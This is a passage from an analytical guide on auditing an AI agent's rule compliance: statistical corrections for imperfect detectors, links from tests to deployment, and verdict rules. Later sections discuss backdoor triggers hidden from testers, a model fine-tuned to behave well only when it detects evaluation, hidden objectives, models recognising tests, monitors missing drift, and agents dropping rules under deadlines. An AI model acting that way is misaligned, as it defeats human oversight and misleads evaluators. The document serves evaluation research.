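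The study also shows when the Rogan-Gladen correction fails. If the flagged rate is zero, the corrected estimate is zero or below, even when people have found 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a check that flags nothing can't bound the true rate without independent human data. The insurer could derive a bound of 0.125% from zero flags only because it had measured a sensitivity of 0.8. A check that has caught 0 of 23 known defects might have a sensitivity of zero, in which case there is no bound because calculating it requires dividing by the sensitivity.

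The test conversations over-represented the difficult cases that the judge was worst at, so it would probably catch a larger share in ordinary traffic.

### Rival corrections and when they become unstable

The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, Se + Sp − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. The smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies errors in the numerator. At J = 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes ten points in the estimate. The insurer's detector has a J of 0.795, which is high for a language-model judge, but its estimate is still poor because breaches are rare.

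*Prediction-powered inference* avoids dividing by J. It takes the judge's raw rate and subtracts the average amount by which the judge's labels exceeded the human labels in the calibration set. A refinement, PPI++, starts from the human labels alone and gives the judge more weight the more accurate it is, so a useless judge does little harm. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen, unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on real votes about which of two chatbots gave the better answer, using a tenth of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen.

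Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan-Gladen because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it stays unbiased when breaches are more common in the calibration set than in the sample, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, since Chen and colleagues assume that the calibration set is a random part of the same data. An auditor can usually arrange that for common failures, and PPI++ is then the better choice. For rare failures, the auditor may learn nothing about misses from a random calibration set. If the insurer's agent were exactly at its limit, 300 random conversations would contain no breach about three times in four. An auditor who has to collect breaches separately needs a method that stays unbiased despite the difference in breach rates.

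### Detectors calibrated on another system

The condition that the judge's error rates stay the same often fails when the system under test changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, that answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. One judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

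| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared calibration made the estimate worse than no correction, and its interval indicated the wrong model with high confidence. Separate calibrations removed this false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead. Fiedler suggests measuring J separately for each system and distrusting a shared calibration if the values clearly differ. A shared calibration can also fail when the values are similar, as it did on mathematics questions, where the two values of J were statistically indistinguishable.

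Errors in detecting breaches can depend as much on the setting as on the AI system. Mohl and colleagues refined the instructions for their two models on transcripts that had no back-and-forth between user and agent. When one of the models was later given conversations that did, it mistook the format for a leak of information.

If the insurer replaces the model behind its agent, it should therefore measure the detector's error rates again. Suppose the old agent always gave balances in figures and the new one sometimes writes "just under two thousand pounds". A detector that looks for digits would miss the new disclosures, and the flagged rate would fall even if the breach rate had risen.

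### Errors that differ between groups

A detector can also make more mistakes on some groups of cases than on others within one system. Suppose the insurer's agent breaches the rule in 1 of every 1,000 conversations with both English-speaking and French-speaking callers, but the detector's specificity is 99.5% in English and 98.5% in French. The detector will flag 0.58% of the English conversations and 1.58% of the French ones, so the agent will seem to breach the rule nearly three times as often with French speakers.

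Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found this kind of distortion in a study of whether pressure from users makes models invent facts. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, under six kinds of prompt, and an automatic scorer marked unsupported claims. The scorer did well overall, with an F1 score of 0.916 (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right), but its false-alarm rate was 2.6% under one kind of prompt and 33.3% under another. One type of pressure seemed to raise the rate of invented claims by 9.3 percentage points. When a second model labelled the same responses, the increase was only 2.3 points, which was compatible with no effect.

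These rates come from small groups, such as 7 false alarms among 21 harmless responses, and a statistical test did not rule out that the true rates were equal. A language model, rather than people, also produced the reference labels. But the comparison on identical responses is solid evidence that the scorer inflated one of the study's results.

Correcting each group separately requires a calibration set for each one. When Crayton tried this on another comparison, 48 responses per group were too few, and the corrected difference of 3.2 points had an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Labelling matched cases from both groups by hand and comparing those labels directly was more informative.

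### When human labellers disagree

All these corrections assume that human labels are correct, but people who read the same transcripts often disagree. In the coffee-ordering study, two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations. They agreed on 90% of them, with a kappa of 0.61, but one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9. Seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. Human labels like these probably understate the number of breaches.

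Such misses distort the correction. If a labeller overlooks a breach that the detector caught, the calibration set records a false alarm, and the measured specificity falls. One such mistake per 1,000 conversations would lower the insurer's measured specificity from 99.5% to 99.4%, enough to reduce the corrected breach rate to zero. The auditor should have someone reread every calibration case in which the detector and the labeller disagree.

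Other disagreements come from ambiguity in the rule. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators labelled 120 episodes of a customer-service agent without seeing any automated judge's output. They found it comparatively hard to agree on whether the agent had complied with a written policy. They then met once, settled on a criterion and independently labelled that question again. The criterion counted an episode as compliant if its final state complied, even if the agent had corrected mistakes along the way. The researchers kept the original labels and recorded a written reason for each case they had to settle.

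This procedure is sound, but the criterion would be wrong for the insurer, whose rule counts a disclosure as a breach whatever the agent does afterwards.

More detailed definitions also help with systematic mistakes. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 cases in which most human raters disagreed with most language models about harmful intent. The human raters tended to put a conversation in only one category when several applied. They also flagged alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the definition they had been given.

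Careful reviewers will still disagree about some conversations. The auditor should mark these as undetermined, just like conversations with missing records.

The auditor should report the corrected rate beside the raw one. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses a judge that flags too much. Its main results are the rate of violations that a program could verify and the uncorrected rate that includes the judge's flags. It gives the corrected rate only as a check on how much the judge's errors matter. Fiedler adds that a report should state the calibration set's size and source and the measured sensitivity and specificity, and should make a weaker claim if these are poor.

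### Compliance as a continuous signal

Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, objects to one-time verdicts. An organisation that declares a system compliant after an audit assumes that the system will stay compliant, which Dussert calls the "compliance fiction". But the same model can break rules it used to keep, because users may start asking for things that nobody anticipated. The AI Act requires risk management for high-risk systems to continue throughout their life. Dussert therefore proposes that compliance be a continuous signal, calculated from the system's behaviour in use.

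Dussert's software, GOVLLM, uses language models as judges to score responses against criteria such as data privacy and transparency. It weights and combines the scores, and excludes any tested model that falls below the minimum on any criterion. If the judges disagree by more than a set amount, it sends the case to a person. This is a good idea because most systems with several judges would average the scores and hide the disagreement, but it can't help when all the judges make the same mistake.

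Dussert tested four small models as judges on 49 annotated cases, each with four yes-or-no questions. Their agreement with the annotations, averaged over three question orders, ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%. Changing the order, which should make no difference, lowered one model's agreement on data privacy from 77.5% to 52.5% and another's on transparency by 25 percentage points. Consistency does not prove accuracy, since the model with the lowest agreement was unaffected by order and its stated reasons nearly always matched its scores.

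Each criterion had at most ten cases, and Dussert puts the uncertainty in each figure at up to about 30 points, so the size of the drops is uncertain. Larger models may also be more consistent. An auditor can check any judge for this fault with just two runs, changing the order of the questions between them.

Dussert is right that a verdict goes out of date, but continuous monitoring doesn't remove the need for one. Someone still has to decide whether the insurer may keep its agent running today, and excluding a model for scoring below a minimum, as GOVLLM does, is the same kind of decision. Software that keeps recalculating a score also needs thresholds that account for repeated checks. And if the judges' error rates change along with the system, the score may stay steady while the breach rate rises. GOVLLM can suspend a model whose score drops, but Dussert has not yet tested this feature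 on data from a system in use.

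## From behaviour in the sample to behaviour in use and to inner properties

The auditor drew the 3,000 conversations from March, so the corrected upper bound on the breach rate applies to March. People usually want to know more. The insurer may want to rely on a test it ran before launch, a regulator may ask how the agent will behave in June, and a customer may ask whether the agent secretly aims to talk callers out of claims. Each of these conclusions needs a linking assumption that connects the observed behaviour to something unobserved.

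### From a test to use

Suppose the insurer's staff wrote 3,000 test conversations before launch, and the agent made no disclosure in any of them. Kaur shows that such a result, on its own, puts no limit on the breach rate in use.

1. The test conversations follow one distribution, Q, and real callers produce another, P.
2. A clean test gives an upper bound on the breach rate under Q.
3. Some type of conversation may be extremely rare under Q and very common under P.
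4. If the agent discloses data in exactly those conversations, its breach rate is near zero in the test and near 100% in use.

Any bound on the breach rate in use therefore requires an assumption about how P relates to Q. For example, the insurer might assume that no type of conversation is more than five times as common in use as in the test, and that the agent treats a given conversation the same way in both. The breach rate in use would then be at most five times the rate in the test. The upper bound would rise from 0.0998% to about 0.5%, and the insurer would need nearly 15,000 clean test conversations to meet its tolerance.

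The factor of five is hard to defend, because test prompts often look unlike real ones. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. One measure of similarity was based on shared words, and the other used a neural network to compare meaning. The similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 on one measure and 0.19 on the other, but between benchmark prompts and real queries it was only 0.057 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the real queries, so passing both does not show that a model would do well in ordinary use.

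This comparison gives a reason to demand an argument for the linking assumption, but it does not show that the assumption is false. Kaur points out that the real queries represent ordinary use, while the benchmarks imitate people who want something harmful. The benchmarks could be close to real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that would show whether they are. A difference in wording also does not prove a difference in behaviour, since a model might refuse a dangerous request however someone phrases it.

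Sampling from use avoids most of this difficulty. When the auditor draws conversations at random from March, P and Q are the same for March. No conversations from use exist before launch, but the insurer could let the agent handle a small random share of real calls under supervision and judge it on those.

### Failures that a test hardly ever triggers

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an estimate from testing can be for an agent that behaves exactly like a safe one unless a *trigger* is present. The trigger appears in a share ε of test cases and a larger share δ of cases in use. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car's test data contains little snow, but its owner lives in a snowy region.

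If the evaluator sees m random test cases, there is a chance of (1 − ε)^m that none contains the trigger. A safe agent and an unsafe one then leave the same record, and no single estimate can be right for both. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two agents, the average error in the estimated risk is at least

(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

where L is how much the trigger raises the risk of harm. Suppose the trigger appears in 1 test conversation in 20,000 but 1 real conversation in 10, and the insurer's agent always discloses data when it appears. After 3,000 tests, the average error could not be guaranteed to be below about 2.2 percentage points, more than twenty times the insurer's tolerance.

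The proof assumes that the evaluator sees only outputs and has no data from use. It is also a worst-case proof, so it shows that such agents are possible, not that they are common.

Srivastava separately treats evaluators who choose each test in light of earlier answers, scattering the triggers so that every query has the same small chance of hitting one, whatever the evaluator's strategy. But on average the triggers are then no more common in use than in the test, so the guaranteed error is tiny. With the same ε and 3,000 tests, it is about a hundredth of the insurer's tolerance.

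Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a trigger that no tester can find but that is present in every real case. Whoever supplies the inputs in use holds a secret key that the tester lacks. This is a realistic worry if someone might have sabotaged the agent. It is much less relevant to an honest mistake, such as mishandling a joint account, because a tester can think of joint accounts without a key.

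### Circumstances that change how agents follow a rule

Ordinary circumstances can act as triggers too. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant and recommend one of five suppliers for toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but had no environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified one charged $5,200. The researchers varied how the instructions described an environmental regulation and its enforcement, and what else was happening at the company. The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier.

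| Model | Rule stated as a command, no fine mentioned | Same command, small fine and unlikely audit | Neutral statement that a regulation exists, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Mistral Small | 96% | 84% | 72% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

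Mentioning a $2,400 fine made some models *less* likely to follow the command. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres in which parents arrived late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Under the neutral wording with a small fine, Grok's rate rose from 8% to 92% when the instructions mentioned that another company had been fined.

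Deadlines had the most consistent effect. With the same wording and fine, every model fell to 9% or lower when an employee claimed urgency. With an added instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asks, only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100%.

Okamoto and colleagues ran each combination 25 times, which leaves an interval about 20 percentage points wide, so small differences between combinations mean little. A fall from 100% to 34% is far too large to be chance. More seriously, some of the choices they count as non-compliant may not be breaches. The neutral wording contains no command, and in a third version they told the model that certification was not mandatory. Their headline range across models, from 43.5% to 89.5%, pools all three wordings, so it measures how often models chose a certified supplier, which is not quite the same as how often they obeyed a rule.

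The results under the command are the cleanest evidence. They come from one purchasing scenario and mostly from open-weight models, so we cannot use them to predict how large the effect would be for the insurer's agent. But they make it unsafe to assume that an agent that follows a rule in one setting will follow it in another.

Suppose the insurer's agent breaches its rule in 1 of 10,000 calm conversations and 1 of 100 hurried ones. In March, 2% of callers are in a hurry, and the overall breach rate is about 0.03%, well within the tolerance. Then a flood hits the region and 40% of callers are in a hurry. The rate rises to about 0.41%, four times the tolerance, although the agent has not changed.

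The auditor could hardly have foreseen this from the March sample. It would contain about 60 hurried conversations, and even if none contained a breach, the upper bound on the breach rate in such conversations would be 4.9%. An auditor who expects floods should sample hurried conversations separately and report their breach rate alongside the overall one.

### Updates and drift

If the insurer replaces the model behind its agent, the March record describes a system that no longer answers calls. To judge the new version by that record, the insurer must assume that the new version breaches the rule no more often than the old one. It can test part of this assumption by replaying stored conversations through the new version. But once the new agent words an answer differently, the caller's stored reply may no longer make sense, so a replay can show only what the agent would do next at each point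 in an old conversation, not how a new conversation would develop.

The old record can still inform the auditor's beliefs before a new test, especially if the change was small. It is supporting evidence, like the record of earlier products that Littlewood and Strigini considered, and the auditor would still need a fresh sample.

Behaviour can also *drift* from what was approved while every action remains permitted. Many companies control agents with an alarm that compares each action with a fixed list of rules. In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) proves that the alarm's output cannot show whether an agent's overall behaviour still matches the approved pattern. One sequence of actions can match the pattern and another can depart from it without either setting off the alarm.

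Fernandez then built a monitor that keeps a fixed summary of the agent's early behaviour. Its score combines three quantities:

- how far the mix of tools has moved from the original mix (weight 0.40);
- the average riskiness of the tools in use (0.35);
- how far the length of delegation chains, in which agents pass tasks to other agents, has moved from its original level (0.25).

In simulations, the agent behaved normally for 50 steps and then drifted gradually. The rule alarm never went off, but the monitor's own alarm did when the score reached 0.20.

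| What changed | Detected in a 300-step run | Detected in a 1,000-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tools fell from 75% to 15% of actions, and borderline tools rose from 20% to 75% | Step 256 | Step 794 |
| Delegation chains grew from 1 to 5 | Step 130 | Step 336 |
| Safe tools fell to 20%, borderline tools rose to 60% and risky tools to 20% | Step 258 | Step 802 |

The rule alarm did not fire, but this is not really a finding, because none of the simulated agent's six tools was forbidden and its delegation chains stayed well below the limit of 10. The drift was also artificial. Fernandez tried the monitor in two real software frameworks as well, but in one of them a simple program replaced the language model, and tests on agents run by live language models remain future work. The threshold left little margin, since in one run the score was already 0.15 for the approved behaviour and only 0.22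 after the drift.

An ordinary anomaly detector compared the agent's behaviour with the agent's recent history. As the agent's mix of tools changed, the detector's score peaked at 0.388 and then fell to 0.270, because the recent history by then included the drift. An auditor should therefore compare later behaviour with a fixed baseline, such as the audited month.

Drift is a breach only if the requirement limits it, but it can undermine a linking assumption. Suppose the insurer's agent retrieved account data in 30% of conversations in March and in 60% by June. If 1 retrieval in 500 leads to an improper disclosure, the breach rate has doubled from 0.06% to 0.12% and now exceeds the tolerance. The insurer can detect the change in retrievals long before it could detect the change in breaches by sampling conversations.

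### Whether behaviour can show that a hidden objective is absent

A *hidden objective* is an aim that a system pursues without revealing it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no behavioural test can establish that a model lacks one.

1. Laws and other governance rules increasingly require evidence that models lack hidden objectives and similar dangerous properties.
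2. The evidence on offer is mostly behavioural, meaning that it consists of what a model did in tests.
3. A model that hides an objective during testing can leave the same record as a model that never had one.
4. If both models would leave the same record, the record cannot show which of them the assessor is looking at.

So behavioural evidence cannot verify what the rules require. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile*, even if it is true, when outsiders cannot reproduce the check or when the observations do not justify the claim.

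The fourth premise is secure. If both models are equally likely to produce the record, its likelihood ratio is 1, so the record should not change anyone's mind and more tests of the same kind would not help.

The first premise is more doubtful as a statement about law. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and estimated the level of model access implicit in the evidence each one accepts. They checked four against the primary text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also concede that a company may satisfy a statute through documents or its own attestation, even if no outsider could verify the underlying claim. California's SB 53 is an example. Even its clause on deception concerns a model's behaviour, so a company can comply without anyone having shown that its model has no hidden objective.

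Many other requirements concern only conduct. For example, whether the insurer's agent disclosed account data to an unverified caller in March does not depend on the agent's aims.

Seth and Sankarapu accept much of this. They think behavioural evidence is enough to put bounds on bias and to show that a capability is present, since a model that completes a task must be able to do it. Showing that a capability is *absent* is harder, because a model may perform below its ability. They would revise their view if evaluators routinely used behavioural evidence alone to catch hidden objectives before release.

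The third premise depends on how well a model conceals its objective, because clean tests are weaker evidence against a better-concealed objective. Suppose a model with a hidden objective reveals it in 1 test out of 1,000, and a model without one never shows the same behaviour. A run of 3,000 clean tests then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05 for a hidden objective versus none, which is strong evidence that the objective is absent. If the model reveals its objective only once in a million tests, the ratio is 0.997 and the clean run is almost no evidence.

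Nobody knows how often a real model with an unknown objective reveals it in its behaviour. Researchers can train a model to hide an objective and count how often it gives the objective away, but one that arose by accident might be easier or harder to detect than one they planted.

### What the indistinguishability proof assumes

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version of the third and fourth premises. The theorem has three assumptions:

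- the evaluator observes a finite set of interactions;
- a model's behaviour may depend on cues that are correlated with being under test;
- two different inner aims exist that lead to identical behaviour in every tested interaction and different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test confined to those interactions can identify the model's aim. The last assumption contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem mainly serves to make the argument precise. Its practical relevance depends on whether real models satisfy that assumption.

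To show that a model can do this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small one, Llama-3.2-3B. It complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when the prompt conveyed the same intent implicitly. This required only ordinary training and no special capabilities. Because Santos-Grueiro trained the model to behave this way, the result does not show how often such behaviour arises unintentionally.

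A model can also depend on test cues without any hidden aim. In one of Santos-Grueiro's illustrations, an agent must cross a grid that contains lava. Every test layout has guardrails beside the bridge, but only half of the layouts in use have them. One agent relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. Another has the goal of saving steps, and takes a shortcut through the lava when it detects few guardrails. Both pass every test but can fail in use. The difference matters for a claim about their aims, but not for a rule against entering lava.

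Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change between testing and use. A model can behave differently only to the extent that it can tell the two apart. If V is the largest difference in the probability of any action, and I is the information that the model's observations carry about its setting, then

V ≤ √(2 × I)

By the same reasoning, if the best possible guess from everything the model can observe is right 57% of the time, when chance gives 50%, then V is at most 14 percentage points. The best guess would have to be right no more than 50.05% of the time to guarantee that the insurer's breach rate differs by no more than 0.1 points. Written benchmarks are unlikely to meet that standard if they differ from real queries as much as Kaur's comparison suggests.

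The March sample easily meets this condition. The auditor drew the conversations after they had ended, so the agent had no cue about which ones anyone would read. This is a major advantage of sampling from use over testing. The agent could still have an aim that it would act on only in a situation that did not arise in March, such as an unusually large claim.

### Models that recognise tests

A model's ability to recognise tests matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the tests it takes, behaves perfectly in those, and behaves in the rest as it would in use. A test then has only a 20% chance of exposing a breach that would occur in use, just as if the breach detector had a sensitivity of 0.2. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the breach rate in use is about 0.5%, compared with 0.0998% if the model recognises none of them. If it recognises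 all of them, the tests place no upper bound on that rate.

Evaluators can try to make it harder for a system to recognise that it is being tested, as Okamoto and colleagues did by presenting their purchasing task as a workplace chat. But a realistic setting may not prevent this, so an auditor also needs a way to estimate how often systems recognise the test.

One approach is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it might be under test. If the count includes only genuine suspicions, it gives a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, because a model can do so without writing it down. The count may miss more of these cases in newer models. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.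 OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey worries that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as more of a model's thinking happens internally.

### Evidence from inside the model

*Interpretability* research studies the internal workings of models. It could distinguish two models that behave alike, if they differ internally in a way researchers can recognise. A common tool is the *probe*, a simple classifier that takes as input a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes while processing text.

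Seth and Sankarapu describe experiments in which probes detected 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. In other experiments on reasoning models, a probe showed that an internal signal associated with refusing a request dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, and someone who read only the answer would have missed this.

Like other detectors, such a probe would mostly raise false alarms if deception were rare. Researchers also measured the error rates on deception they already knew about, and a different kind of deception might produce different activations. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a developer could train a model to produce the internal pattern that a probe detects, even if that pattern has no bearing on the model's safety.

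Srivastava calculates how much data an evaluator would need to estimate risk with a probe. The calculation corrects the share of cases that the probe flags with what is in effect the Rogan-Gladen formula. A sufficient number of cases from use is

(18 / (J² × e²)) × ln(12 / η)

where J is Youden's J for the probe, e is the largest acceptable error, and η is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With a J of 0.795, an error of 0.1 percentage points and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the formula gives about 156 million conversations. The formula is conservative, and fewer might do. But an auditor who has conversations from use can usually look for disclosures directly, so a probe is more valuable for properties that the text does not reveal.

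Blind audits test whether people can find a hidden objective without knowing what it is. In the exercise that Seth and Sankarapu describe, one group gave a model a hidden objective and several teams tried to discover it. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. This shows that skilled people can sometimes find a planted objective. It is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability, because the data may have helped as much as the tools. The exercise also doesn't show how confident to be when a team finds nothing. Measuring that would require teams to audit models without a planted objective as well, and organisers to count both misses and false alarms.

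Access is another obstacle, because this kind of work requires a model's weights (the numbers set during training), its activations and suitable test data. According to Seth and Sankarapu, current rules do not give independent evaluators such access, and voluntary arrangements with developers mostly cover behavioural testing. The European AI Office's new power to obtain access to models could reduce this obstacle if the Office uses it to examine their internals.

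Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which an outside evaluator would reproduce three kinds of evidence inside a secure computing environment:

- a probe that predicts when the property in question is relevant;
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

The evaluator would set minimum standards in advance and publish the result even if the evidence did not replicate. Probes and smaller experiments are considered feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but gathering the full set of evidence is not yet considered feasible for models with more than 405 billion.

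Requiring three kinds of evidence is sensible because a developer would find it harder to game all three at once. However, the trial covers only claims that an evaluator can decide on a set of test cases, such as "the model refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons". The claim that a model has no hidden objective is not of this kind, so the trial could strengthen evidence about refusals without settling the question that motivated the proposal.

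Some leading interpretability researchers have lowered their ambitions too. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer models towards solving specific safety problems. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the speaker names Anthropic's research on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one influence on this change.

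Anthropic announced in December 2026 that it had made a similar move over the past year. Lindsey writes that the company's interpretability team now focuses on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. For now, an auditor with access to such a tool could use it much as the insurer uses its detector, to choose which conversations people should read first.

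## Choosing the verdict and stating its limits

After counting the breaches and establishing which conversations the count represents, an auditor still has to turn the count into a verdict. Engineers have the same problem when they test machined parts or water samples, because every measurement has some uncertainty. They use a *decision rule*, which sets in advance how that uncertainty will affect whether they accept or reject an item.

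### Comparing the estimate directly with the limit

The simplest decision rule, which engineers call *simple acceptance*, is to accept an item whenever its measured value is within the limit. Under this rule, a decision about an item measured almost exactly at the limit has up to a 50% chance of being wrong, according to *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the International Organization of Legal Metrology's edition of the guide JCGM 106.

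A larger sample does not solve this problem. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, analysed a rule that factories use to approve suppliers. A supplier passes if an index of how reliably its parts stay within specification is estimated to be at least 1.33, often from only 20 to 50 parts. If the true index is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows. More data narrows the range of true values for which the outcome is close to a coin toss, but halving that range takes four times as many parts.

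Under simple acceptance, the insurer's agent would pass if the 3,000 conversations contained at most three breaches. An agent with a true breach rate just above the tolerance of 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 65% of the time, and one at twice the tolerance about 15% of the time. With 300,000 conversations, the agent just above the tolerance would still pass about 52% of the time, but the one at twice the tolerance would almost never pass.

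Simple acceptance is reasonable when the uncertainty is small compared with the tolerance. OIML describes one use in which inspectors accept a measuring instrument this way only if twice the standard uncertainty (the typical size of the measurement error) is at most a third of the largest permitted error. By the same rule of thumb, the insurer would need about 36,000 conversations.

The auditor also has to decide which quantity to compare with the limit. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models that locate people in mines from phone recordings of the magnetic field. They base the decision to deploy on the *5% quantile*, the performance that 95% of training runs reach, because users get a single trained model rather than the average one. One configuration easily passed a test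 of its mean performance, but its 5% quantile was less than a tenth of chance level.

The insurer would have this problem if it ran ten versions of its agent and only one disclosed data, in 1 conversation in 200. With equal traffic, the average rate would be 1 in 2,000, which is within the tolerance, but callers who reached that one version would face five times the tolerated rate.

### Guard bands

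A *guard band* is a safety margin between the legal limit and the stricter limit an assessor applies to the measured value when deciding whether to accept a system. Suppose waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre, and a laboratory's standard uncertainty is 0.5. If the laboratory accepts only readings up to 9.2, the guard band is 0.8.

That width comes from ISO 14253-1, an international standard for inspecting machined parts and measuring equipment. In the Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), the default is to accept an item only if its true value has at least a 95% probability of meeting the specification. When errors follow a bell curve and are small compared with the permitted range, this requires a guard band of 1.65 times the standard uncertainty. Earlier editions used a factor of 2, which by OIML's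 calculation would limit the chance of wrongly accepting an item to 2.3%.

A guard band causes some good items to fail. Water with a true mercury level of 9.5 meets the limit, but the laboratory would reject it about three times in four. The insurer's zero-breach test also rejects some agents that are well within the tolerance.

An assessor can also put a guard band on the other side of the limit to avoid punishing someone who has done nothing wrong. In an example from OIML, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only for readings of 107 km/h or more.

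With guard bands on both sides of the limit, readings that fall within the bands prove neither compliance nor non-compliance. ISO 14253-1 calls this range the *uncertainty zone*. For an AI system, the corresponding verdict is "undetermined".

### Three verdicts for the insurer

In the insurer's case, the auditor calculates a lower and an upper bound on the breach rate, each with 95% confidence. The verdict is compliant if the upper bound is at or below the tolerance, non-compliant if the lower bound is above it, and undetermined otherwise. This rule assumes that the labels are reliable and the conversations are independent.

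| Breaches in 3,000 conversations | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0998% | Compliant |
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.158% | Undetermined |
| 3 | 0.027% | 0.26% | Undetermined |
| 6 | 0.087% | 0.39% | Undetermined |
| 7 | 0.11% | 0.44% | Non-compliant |

Zero breaches therefore means compliant, 1 to 6 means undetermined, and 7 or more means non-compliant. Non-compliance starts at seven because an agent exactly at the limit would produce six or more breaches about 8% of the time, which is too often to rule out such an agent at 95% confidence. It would produce seven or more only about 3% of the time.

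The range for undetermined is wide, and many agents will fall into it.

| True breach rate | Chance of "compliant" | Chance of "undetermined" | Chance of "non-compliant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 78% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | 60% | 39% |
| 1 in 300 | under 0.1% | 13% | 87% |

The rule seldom gives a wrong verdict, but it often gives none. An agent that breaches at twice the tolerated rate has a 60% chance of receiving no verdict. With 30,000 conversations, the verdict would be compliant for 20 or fewer breaches and non-compliant for 40 or more. An agent that breaches at half the tolerated rate would then be found compliant 92% of the time instead of 22%.

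An agent with one breach and an agent with six can both get the verdict "undetermined", though the evidence against the second is much stronger. The auditor should therefore always report the number of breaches and both bounds. The auditor may also sample more conversations, but only under a plan made beforehand.

Under a "never" rule, the bounds do not matter. A single confirmed disclosure is enough for a verdict of non-compliant. If the sample is clean, the verdict is undetermined, unless the rule covers a closed period and the auditor has checked every conversation in it.

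The three-way rule gives a reliable verdict only if its bounds are reliable. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) applies the same rule to a score that combines a system's accuracy, robustness and explainability. The verdict is pass if the whole interval is above the threshold, fail if it is all below, and undecided if it crosses. In a simulation, one program checked whether an agent was allowed to act, and another checked afterwards whether the action matched the permission. The combined score was 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847. Wrongly treating errors in the two programs' scores as independent would have narrowed the interval to between 0.773 and 0.843. With a threshold of 0.77, this would change the verdict from undecided to pass.

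Their combined score is less convincing as a measure of compliance because high accuracy can make up for poor robustness. A regulator that cares about all three would do better to set a separate limit for each.

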